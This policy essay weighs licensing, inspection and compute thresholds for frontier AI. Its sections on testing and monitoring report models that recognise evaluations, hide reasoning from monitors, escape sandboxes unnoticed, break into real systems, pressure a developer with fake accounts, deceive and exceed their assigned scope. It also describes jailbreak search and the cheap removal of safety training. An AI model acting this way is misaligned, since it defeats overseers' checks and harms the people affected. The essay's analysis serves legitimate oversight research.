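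Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of AI's effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. Resilience includes repairing vulnerable software, keeping backups that an intruder can't reach and screening orders for dangerous DNA. Its great advantage is that it works whoever built the model. A patched hospital network is safer from attackers using a Chinese open-weight model or a stolen American one, neither of which a US licence could stop.

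Some of this is already US policy. Much of the June order concerned defence, including a clearing house to coordinate software repairs and better access to security tools for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Because these repairs take time, resilience can benefit from the delay that comes with approval. A few weeks between a model's completion and its release allow defenders to use it first. Even *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* accepts early access for defenders. Resilience is weaker where defence is slow or has no known method. Engineers can distribute a software patch in days, but a vaccine for a new pathogen takes months at best, and nobody yet knows how to protect a society from an AI system that is working against it and plans better than its defenders.

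## What would be regulated: the model, the company or the computing power

A rule has to apply to something specific. Carpenter and Ezell observe that the FDA regulates the molecule even more than the company that makes it. The IAEA regulates nuclear material. AI has no equally obvious target for regulation. Lawmakers have tried the model, the company that develops it and the computing power used to train it, and each choice leaves out some dangers.

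### The model

A model is the natural thing to approve, because it is what companies release and testers examine. Unlike a drug molecule, though, a model can change after approval. If a regulator approves a model because it refuses to help with weapons, anyone who has the weights can still train the refusals away, often cheaply. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues undid the safety training of one version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

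A model's abilities can also grow while its weights stay the same. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that works through a problem before answering and does better on many tasks when it has more time. A regulator who had tested it with a minute per question would not have learned what it could do with an hour. They also doubt that hundreds of small models working together are safer than one large model just because each took less compute to train.

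Customers' changes to an AI model make it harder for regulators to learn from experience. The FDA can combine reports from thousands of patients because they all took the same drug. Carpenter and Ezell point out that this is difficult when every customer may be running a different version of a model. If a hospital's customised chatbot gives dangerous advice, the regulator has to work out whether the fault lies in the original model or in the hospital's changes before it can warn anyone else.

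A law therefore needs a rule for when a changed model counts as a new one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission applies the EU's AI Act, treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run. Whatever its developer does to it afterwards belongs to the same model, so the developer must assess its risks throughout its life. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, another company that changes the model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original, which is far more than a $200 job uses.

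*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the state's frontier AI law, requires developers to publish a new report when they release a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. Large developers decide for themselves what counts as substantial and explain how in their safety plans.

Both rules are understandable, since no regulator could review every small change to every model. But approval under either rule would apply only to the model the developer released, which could be quite different from the one a customer is using.

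### Approval before training or before release

Regulating the model also raises a problem of timing, because some of the dangers arise before anyone outside the company can use it. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that keeps a powerful model to itself and uses it to trade on financial markets. In another of their scenarios, a developer unknowingly uses a misaligned model, one whose goals differ from those its developer intended, to build its successors or monitor the company's security. That model could then compromise several others without ever going on sale.

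A regulator could deal with these cases by also requiring approval before training, as Cole Salvador proposes, but it would have much less to examine at that stage.

| | Approval before a large training run | Approval before release |
|---|---|---|
| What the regulator can examine | The developer's plans, security and past conduct | The finished model |
| Dangers the decision can still prevent | Theft, misuse inside the company and harm after release | Mainly harm after release |

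| What a refusal costs the developer | A plan, and perhaps some months of reserved computing time | A finished product that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars |

The cost of refusing a model after training probably affects officials as well as companies, because it is hard to tell a developer that it has wasted several hundred million dollars, especially if the evidence of danger is weak. A refusal before training is cheaper but easier to dispute, because the evidence is a forecast. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a model's capabilities are hardest to establish during training and may sometimes be indeterminate until it ends.

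The amount of compute is one thing a developer knows in advance, because it has to reserve the chips. The EU therefore expects developers to estimate a model's training compute before the main run begins and, if it will pass the higher of the Act's two thresholds, to notify the Commission within two weeks. They do not have to wait for an answer.

### The company

Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is to regulate the companies that build frontier models. Their sample law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and they would also consider a test based only on compute spending.

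Their main comparison is with banks. A drug company can do little to make a pill more dangerous after shipping it, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight, so supervisors watch the whole bank. A model that customers use over the internet is more like a bank account than a pill, because its safety depends every day on how well the company monitors it and guards against intruders.

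A rule for companies can also cover dangers that do not come from any single model. A spy might steal a training method that lets a rival government build powerful models. An employee might sabotage the company's safety systems, or its managers might quietly abolish an internal check. The danger can also come from combining models. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a developer with one very capable model that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker one that has it. Each might pass a test alone, but together they could help someone make a pathogen.

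The proposal avoids much of the argument over what counts as a new model, because reporting would not depend on whether a company called something a new model or an update. A company could report at regular intervals on any major new capability in anything it is training, storing or selling, and separately before a decision that might cause a large jump in capability or risk.

Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what the companies would have to do. The requirements could range from publishing information to the constant supervision that nuclear power plants receive. A law that regulates companies could therefore use approval, inspection or both. Banking law uses both, since a government grants a bank its charter and then sends examiners.

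A company could try to evade such a law by splitting its spending among several subsidiaries. Courts and regulators can already treat companies under common control as one, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think such tricks would be easy to notice in an industry with so few leading firms. California's law counts affiliates' revenue along with the developer's own revenue.

Cheap but dangerous models are a much bigger problem. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained its R1 model for only $6 million, although *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, notes that its full development cost seems to have been much higher. If a small company can reproduce a frontier capability a year or two later for a fraction of the price, a $1 billion test will miss it. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they don't have a very good answer for dangerous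 systems behind the frontier. They suggest strengthening critical infrastructure, and argue that the leading companies would still need special attention because new kinds of risk are likely to appear first at those companies.

Revenue seems a worse test than compute spending for deciding which developers to regulate. New York's legislature first passed a version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that applied to developers spending more than $100 million a year on compute, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. The final version follows California, which places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A start-up that had spent $2 billion of investors' money on training and sold nothing would escape those heaviest duties, even if it had the most capable model in the world.

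### How to count training compute

For many language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, mostly its weights, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training text. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter. About two of these (a multiplication and an addition) are used to make a prediction, and about four to work out how the parameter should change.

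A model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens therefore needs

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations,

or almost exactly 10²⁶. The Commission's guidelines give a second method, which multiplies the number of chips by the time they run, their top speed and the share of that speed they actually reach. Using the guidelines' figures for Nvidia's H100 chip, 989 trillion operations a second at 50% of capacity, 25,000 chips would need about 90 days for this run. Having two methods is helpful because an official can compare the developer's account of the model with the number of chips in the building.

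The example model falls 4% short of the 10²⁶ threshold in American state laws, and 5% more text would put it over the threshold. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports a worry that companies will stay just below it to avoid regulation. The EU accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, which could put this model on either side of the American threshold.

Lawmakers also have to decide which computing counts. California includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards its successes. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite estimates from 2025 that these later stages used 10% to 20% of the total, so counting them would probably push the example over the threshold.

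The Commission counts the compute a developer spends generating private training data, including data the developer discards, but not the compute for safety tests or failed experiments. When a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger "parent" model, a method called distillation, the Commission also leaves out the compute used to train the parent. A small model could therefore gain much of a large one's ability and still fall below the threshold.

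None of these laws counts the computing power that customers use when they run a model, although using more of it on a question can improve the answer. If the laws did count it, a modest but popular model might exceed any threshold just by answering millions of questions.

### What the thresholds require

President Biden's 2023 executive order contained the first compute threshold in force anywhere, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. The order is gone, but state lawmakers kept its figure of 10²⁶. The main laws compared as follows in mid-2026:

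| Law | Compute threshold | Company test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, basic duties | 10²³ operations, for models that generate language, or images or video from text | None | Technical documents, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data |
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | 10²⁵, though the Commission can also designate smaller models | None | The basic duties, plus risk assessment and reduction, model evaluations, incident reports and cybersecurity |
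| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Public reports on new models and incident reports to the state; large developers must also publish and follow a safety plan and report on risks from internal use |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Same as California | Close to California's, with incident reports normally due within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Same as California | Close to California's, plus a yearly registration from 2027 and independent audits from 2028 |

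None of these laws requires a developer to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model. The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026, and the AI Act also lets it ask them to restrict or withdraw a model, but only after it learns of a problem.

Illinois comes closest to requiring a licence, at least on paper. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version that predates the governor's signature, bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a fee. But the statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and whom to contact, and that version gives officials no power to refuse it because a model is dangerous. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, which over a year comes to less than 0.1% of the revenue of even the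 smallest company covered.

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the Illinois audit requirement as the first of its kind in any state. Auditors will check whether a company has complied with the law and followed its own safety plan, which is closer to inspection than to approval. A company with a weak plan could pass the audit by following it.

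The EU's threshold for systemic risk covers many more models than the American thresholds. CSIS found that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above 10²⁶ operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Anthropic's Mythos, which had alarmed Washington the month before, was not among the three. Developers often keep their training compute secret, so its absence probably reflects missing information more than a small training run. This secrecy is a serious weakness in a legal test that is supposed to be objective. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by January 2027, and it must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

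A fixed compute threshold can also become too high to cover dangerous small models and too low to single out the most advanced ones. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that pace has continued since Biden's order, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations in late 2023 now takes around 4 × 10²⁴, which is below even the EU's higher threshold. Meanwhile, the largest developers keep using more compute. Crowell & Moring cite a projection of about 30 models above 10²⁶ by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

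The EU uses compute as a first filter, which officials can partly correct in both directions. The Commission can designate a model that falls below the compute threshold. A developer whose model is above it can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but must supply the evidence.

The cybersecurity test in the federal government's June 2026 order avoids the problem by setting no compute figure, and it is closer to the actual danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers have a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities if those capabilities trigger legal duties. The order reduces that incentive by leaving the test to the government, but only for models that companies submit voluntarily.

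### Chips compared with fissile material

Supporters of an IAEA for AI often treat advanced chips as the counterpart of fissile material, the plutonium and enriched uranium that make a bomb possible. There is a good case for this, since both are physical, scarce and very hard to make. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) rejects the comparison but describes how concentrated the chip industry is. Nvidia dominates the design of the most advanced chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company dominates their production, using machines from a single Dutch company, ASML.

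Chips are easier to count than plutonium because they are separate objects, and a manufacturer can number each one before it leaves the factory. At the Rokkasho plant in Japan, enough plutonium for several bombs could go missing within the ordinary measurement error.

An inspector would learn much less from counting chips than from measuring uranium enrichment. Reactor fuel is usually below 5% uranium-235, while a bomb typically uses about 90%, so the enrichment level is a clue to the owner's intentions. AI chips have mostly civilian uses, and the same chips can be used to train a frontier model one month and to answer customers' questions the next. By counting them, the inspector would find out how much computing the owner could do, but not what it was for.

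Training a model also doesn't use up the chips. A reactor consumes its fuel and a bomb destroys its core, so the IAEA can keep accounts that must explain where every kilogram went. The 25,000 chips in the example could complete four such training runs in a year, and an inspector who counted them every January would find the same number as if they had done none. Accounts for compute therefore have to record how long the chips ran and what they were used for, which requires much closer access than counting them.

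The IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium has been 8 kg for decades because the physics of a bomb does not change. But chips become more useful every year as training methods improve, so any limit on them would need regular revision.

AI chips might be better compared to the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Both are reusable and dual-use, and their output depends on how many there are, how fast they work and how long they run. Inspectors therefore monitor how an operator has arranged its centrifuges and sample what they produce. The comparison is limited because a training run produces a file that anyone with access can copy, rather than a material that inspectors can weigh and seal.

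### The critics and the reply about hardware

That difference is central to the objection that Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a British institute for international affairs, raise in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023). They argue that nobody can build a nuclear weapon without special materials, which leave tiny, measurable traces that can expose secret work. AI is mostly software with general uses, so they think it would be difficult or even impossible to contain, especially when developers publish their models. They also saw no hard scientific evidence at the time that AI posed a catastrophic risk. They prefer a regulator like the FDA, with staged releases, audits and risk assessments, alongside an international body that would gather evidence as the UN's climate panel does.

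Horowitz and Kahn agree that AI has no real equivalent of plutonium. They describe the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others cannot get elsewhere. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of Nvidia chips to China despite American controls, and Chinese companies may in time learn to make comparable ones. Horowitz and Kahn also argue that even one old, crude bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. If models slightly behind the frontier are good enough for most business, criminal and military uses, controlling the frontier achieves less. They too name the FDA among their preferred regulatory models, along with international bodies for aviation and telecommunications.

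These objections also apply to FDA-style approval, because drug approval depends on an identifiable product as much as nuclear inspection depends on identifiable material. If software is too easy to change and copy for inspectors to control, a regulator will also struggle to keep an approved model unchanged or an unapproved one out of circulation. Approval has an advantage while a model stays on its developer's own computers, but it loses most of that advantage once someone publishes or steals the weights.

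Supporters of inspection reply that even intangible software is trained on physical hardware. Carpenter and Ezell make a limited version of this argument, saying that the company supplying the computing power may notice a large training run even if the developer hides it. The 25,000 chips in the example, together with their cooling and other equipment, would draw roughly 35 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes.

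The reply works for the largest training runs, but much less well for smaller ones as methods improve. It also partly holds after training, because a model needs chips to run. Somebody who stole a frontier model and wanted to run 10,000 copies at once would need a data centre, which a government might find or shut down. But someone who wanted one copy to answer questions about growing a pathogen could make do with a few machines in an office.

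## Whether tests can show that a model is safe enough

Once a regulator has chosen which models to cover, it needs evidence to decide whether to approve each one. For a drug, most of the evidence comes from clinical trials. AI developers test their models heavily too, but a model could pass all of today's tests and still be dangerous.

### What a trial tells the FDA

Carpenter and Ezell point out that reviewers of a new drug already know most of the harms to look for. The company also registers the trial's plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick a measure that favors the drug after seeing the results.

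In a drug trial, thousands of people take the same molecule, and the company counts how many are harmed. Human biology doesn't change much from year to year, so this rate is a fair guide to the rate among later patients, as long as they resemble the volunteers. Nobody has a comparable rate for AI harms without precedent.

### Four kinds of evidence about a model

Capability tests measure what a model can do. Testers set it tasks, such as breaking into a practice network, and score the results, or they compare people who have the model's help with people who don't. Britain's AI Security Institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems, including their abilities in cyberattack, chemistry and biology, by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A low score can be strong evidence of safety, because a model that cannot plan an attack cannot help anyone plan one. But the testers have to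 be sure that the model performed as well as it could, and that better instructions or tools would not have raised its score.

In adversarial testing, often called red-teaming, people try to make the model misbehave by looking for ways around its refusals or putting it in situations where lying would help it finish a task. Other researchers study the model's internal calculations, looking for patterns such as those that accompany deception. This could in principle expose an aim hidden by the model's answers, but nobody can yet interpret a whole model this way.

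Developers can combine all this evidence in a written safety argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, is a long example covering Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model that the company was using only internally. Anthropic argues in one part, through eight numbered claims, that there is little risk of a misaligned model causing a catastrophe, for instance by sabotaging safety research or escaping from the company's computers. The first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to get past Anthropic's checks unnoticed. Much of the rest depends on this, because the absence of serious sabotage from the company's records is much less reassuring if the models could have hidden it. Anthropic lists as limitations that this claim may be wrong and that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

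### How many tests are enough

Suppose a regulator will accept a particular failure, such as complete instructions for making a nerve agent, at most once in a million requests. Testers send the model n independent requests and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is given by

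(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound. To bring it down to one in a million, the testers need about three million clean results.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures at that rate in a billion requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
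| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

A drug company that sees no liver failure in 3,000 patients gets the same upper bound on the failure rate as an AI tester that sees no failures in 3,000 tests, about one in 1,000. That rate may be good enough for a drug that treats a fatal disease, since each failure harms one patient, but a single failure by an AI model might help somebody kill thousands of people.

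AI testers can send a model three million questions in a few days, while no drug company could enrol three million patients. But marking the answers at two minutes each would take people 100,000 hours. Another AI model could do the marking, but if it missed half of the failures, the testers would need six million questions to establish the same bound. Agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks on their own, take longer still to test. If each trial took eight hours, three million trials would occupy 10,000 copies of the model for 100 days.

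Models that meet the standard can also fail the test by bad luck. A model that fails on average once in two million requests has half the failure rate the regulator allows, yet it has a 78% chance of failing at least once in three million. The regulator could allow one failure, but the testers would then need about 4.7 million requests to support the same bound.

All of this assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use, and a case from Anthropic shows how much the results depend on those assumptions. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four times when Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, or records of the models' work, and found three incidents, or one for every 47,000 transcripts. A fourth incident was in a set of transcripts that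 the search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from many more kinds of work and found nothing else as serious, so the four incidents amounted to one for every 120 million transcripts.

A regulator could not use either figure to estimate how often Claude will break into somebody's computers in a new product. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, where a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. The rate depends almost entirely on how often people make that sort of mistake.

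### Attackers look for the rare failure

Attackers can keep trying different wordings until one works. If one wording in a million gets a model to give nerve agent instructions, a program that tries 100 random wordings a minute will find one in about a week on average. The attacker can then reuse that wording and post it online, and the failure rate for anyone who uses it will be close to 100%.

To assess the risk of deliberate misuse, a regulator therefore needs to know how much work it takes to find a failure. AISI has measured how long its own testers need to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. Between one generation of models and the next, that time rose from minutes to several hours. This is a large improvement, but the testers still got past the safeguards of every system they tried, and several hours would not delay a determined group for long.

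### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that its diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. An AI model could learn to do something similar without anyone intending it, because its training rewards good behaviour in situations that often look like tests. Even millions of good test results would then show only how the model behaves when a situation looks like a test.

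Models now often consider whether they are being evaluated. Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's December findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

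A model may consider whether it is in a test without concluding that it is or behaving any better as a result. But if a regulator assumed the worst and threw out 96% of the results, only 120,000 of three million clean tests would remain, and the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from one in a million to one in 40,000. Even that bound holds only if the remaining runs were typical.

A better score on a safety test can reflect better training or a model's awareness that it is being evaluated. During an AISI security test, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which of these two explanations accounts for the improvement.

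A model that thinks it is in a test may also behave worse than usual. In the four break-ins that Anthropic described, Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access. A person who shoots somebody with a gun they were told was a toy has made a different kind of mistake from a murderer, and evaluators face a similar problem in deciding what to conclude about the models from those break-ins.

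Evaluators can make tests more realistic, for instance by basing them on real user requests. They can also find the internal pattern that appears when a model classifies a situation as a test, weaken it, and see whether the model's behaviour gets worse. These methods help, but they depend on evaluators staying ahead of models that keep improving.

### Catching failures as they happen

If tests can't rule out rare failures, a developer can still try to catch them while the model is in use. Often a second AI model monitors an agent by reading its actions, its chain of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it acts), or both, and can block harmful actions. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked how well this could work on the frontier models that AISI tested before release. They found that many of the properties monitors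 depend on were weakening, some faster than they had expected. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, in *Loss of Oversight*, had predicted this general trend in May, drawing on interviews with 25 experts.

One experiment measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing out any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while no model tested earlier had got beyond about six minutes. Monitoring a model's written reasoning is less useful if the model can do more of the work without writing it down. Another experiment tested whether models could leave particular things out of their written reasoning when told to. Recent models were better at this, although they still had trouble keeping it up over tens of thousands of words.

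The researchers also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandboxes, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. 凤凰网科技 reports that the tested model was a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, and that the monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

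Evidence of this kind also goes out of date quickly. In March 2026 OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented the models' poor control over their written reasoning as reassuring. By November, in another OpenAI paper, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) expected models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grew more intelligent. A regulator who had approved a series of models in March because of the earlier finding would have had to reconsider the approvals before the end of the year.

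### What outside reviewers made of Anthropic's argument

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's argument about misalignment in October 2026 (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the document and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

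Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

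The argument that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities holds only until models gain them, and testers are finding it harder to tell when that will be. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release in June. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its capabilities. METR still thought the model was probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on past trends and information from Anthropic. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research had become harder to measure.

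In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible, though not certain, that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. An approval law would need thresholds like this one, and companies would go to court over them.

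Greater access was of limited help. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. A regulator with legal powers could insist on seeing everything, as the FDA can, although the public would still have to take the regulator's word. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and legal powers would not help a regulator decide which was correct.

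### Enough to refuse, but not to approve

Tests can already give a company good reason to hold a model back. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the assigned task without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. It fell short in staying within its authorised scope and in reporting its work accurately to users.

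To make this decision, OpenAI only had to find that the new model was worse than the old one in ways that mattered. It did not need to know the probability of a catastrophe. But to approve a model as safe, a regulator would need evidence about everything the tests did not cover.

A test can be good enough to justify refusing a model but not good enough to justify approving one. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one new model in ten is dangerous, and a test catches half of the dangerous models while wrongly failing 2% of the safe ones. A model that fails has about a 74% chance of being dangerous, so the regulator should refuse it. A model that passes still has about a 5% chance, down from 10% before the test. If the public will accept only a 1% chance, the test would have to catch about 91% of dangerous models for a pass to justify approval.

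Nobody knows what share of dangerous models today's tests catch, because evaluators have had very few models with known dangerous aims to try them on. Anthropic has partly addressed this by deliberately training models to be misaligned and checking whether its tests would expose them. The misbehaviour was easy to spot, which is mildly reassuring, but a model that became misaligned by accident might behave quite differently from one trained to misbehave.

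Each kind of evidence can reveal a problem more easily than it can rule one out:

| Evidence | A finding that could justify refusal | What approval would also require |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | The model can carry out a dangerous task | Confidence that it tried its hardest, and that better tools would not raise its score |
| Adversarial testing | Testers find a reliable way around the safeguards | Confidence that attackers with more time would not find one |
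| Studies of internals | Researchers find a pattern that drives deception | A method complete enough for a clean result to mean something |
| Written safety argument | Reviewers find that an important step is wrong | Confidence in every step, and in the list of possible harms |

A refusal can also rest on bad evidence. The government's order against Fable in June followed a report of a jailbreak, but according to Anthropic, much weaker models could reproduce the results. A failed test is a much better reason for refusal if models already on sale would pass it. For example, GPT-6.1 apparently did worse than its predecessor on the tests that worried OpenAI.

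An approval regime that makes developers prove safety faces an awkward choice. METR's reviewers thought Anthropic's models probably posed little risk of catastrophe, but they also thought the company had not shown this. An official who applied the burden of proof strictly would have had to refuse those models, and might have to refuse every later one too. The official could instead accept the reviewers' best guess. That may be sensible, but it would mean approving models on expert judgement, which falls far short of what the FDA requires for a new drug.

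### Inspectors need to know what is safe too

Inspection faces this problem too, because somebody has to choose the rule that inspectors check, and AI has no equivalent of the IAEA's threshold of 8 kg of plutonium. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that inspectors could prove that a training run stayed below a certain number of operations, or that a model scored below a certain mark on a risk test, without anyone knowing whether the rule dealt with the danger, which needs a separate analysis.

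Baker and colleagues consider a rule that would require developers, before deploying a model widely, to test how much it helps people obtain weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors would confirm which model the developer had tested and what the result was. If the model had recognised the test, or the testers had missed an easy jailbreak, the result would be misleading even though the inspectors had confirmed it correctly.

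A cap on training compute depends less on tests, because governments can agree that models above a certain size are too risky until more is known about them. This is an advantage of inspection while testing is immature. But governments would still have to decide where to set the cap, and they would give up any large models that would have turned out harmless.

### Would regulation improve the tests?

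Supporters of approval can reply that drug trials also improved once sales depended on them, and the same incentive would probably help with AI. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is premature to talk of auditing AI companies' safety claims. Cotra says the claims are too imprecise to confirm or disprove, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies do report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to game them.

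Cotra proposes that companies and outside investigators produce far more evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Competitors could then copy methods that work, and scientists with no stake in a company could check its conclusions. Companies have little commercial reason to do this, so a regulator could speed up the science considerably by making it a condition of approval, even while its own early decisions rested on weak tests.

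The comparison with drugs has limits, though. Doctors could use what they learned about the liver from one drug to test the next, whereas OpenAI's finding about written reasoning was becoming less useful within nine months. Drug researchers faced a version of test recognition, because patients and doctors tend to report different results when they know who is getting the real drug. They solved it by giving some patients an identical-looking placebo and telling neither patients nor doctors who had which. AI evaluators have to hide the test from the model itself, which will probably be harder with more capable models.

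Regulation seems most likely to improve tests for harms that evaluators can define and provoke, such as help with a cyberattack. With more money, more testers and a record of past failures, evaluators should get steadily better at finding weaknesses. Tests for hidden aims may not improve in the same way, because models may get better at passing them as they get better at reasoning.

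## Whether violations can be detected

A government that has signed a treaty limiting AI training can cheat by lying about what its declared data centres are doing or by training a model on undeclared chips. Baker and colleagues divide verification between these two cases, starting from a framework that the IAEA uses.

### Declared and undeclared computing

If a state declares that a data centre spent March training a medical model, inspectors have to verify that the chips did this and that the model meets the treaty's rules. They also have to verify that the data centre did nothing else in March and that the state has no other large collection of chips.

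A cheat only has to get past one of these four checks, and will choose the easiest. If inspectors have a 95% chance of catching a false report but a 15% chance of finding a hidden data centre, their chance of catching a careful cheat is about 15%. Baker and colleagues therefore judge a verification system by its weakest part. They also limit the task to detecting projects that run thousands of advanced chips for several months. Detecting much smaller projects would require more precise methods and might mean inspecting consumers' computers.

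### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each could in principle contribute to all four checks, so the layers can back each other up.

| Layer | What it observes | What is ready | What remains to be built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The programs and data that a chip runs | Basic versions on some current chips | Versions that can withstand a hostile government, on all AI chips |
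| Network taps | Data passing between chips, or in and out of a data centre | Designs and some standard components | Working devices, and software to compare the traffic with declared work |
| Physical sensors | Power use and other physical signals | Small laboratory trials | Trials in whole data centres, and tamper-proof housings |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know and choose to report | Methods familiar from other fields | Channels that a government cannot easily block |
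| Interviews | Employees' answers, including any inconsistencies | Methods familiar from other fields | Agreed limits on the questions, to protect secrets |
| National intelligence | Whatever spies, intercepted messages and hacking can reveal | Existing agencies | Ways to share evidence that other countries will believe |

Security features inside the chips would show the most. Secure boot makes a chip start only with approved system software, which could then record everything the chip does. Confidential computing lets two parties run an agreed program without showing each other their data, so an inspector could test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the test questions. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

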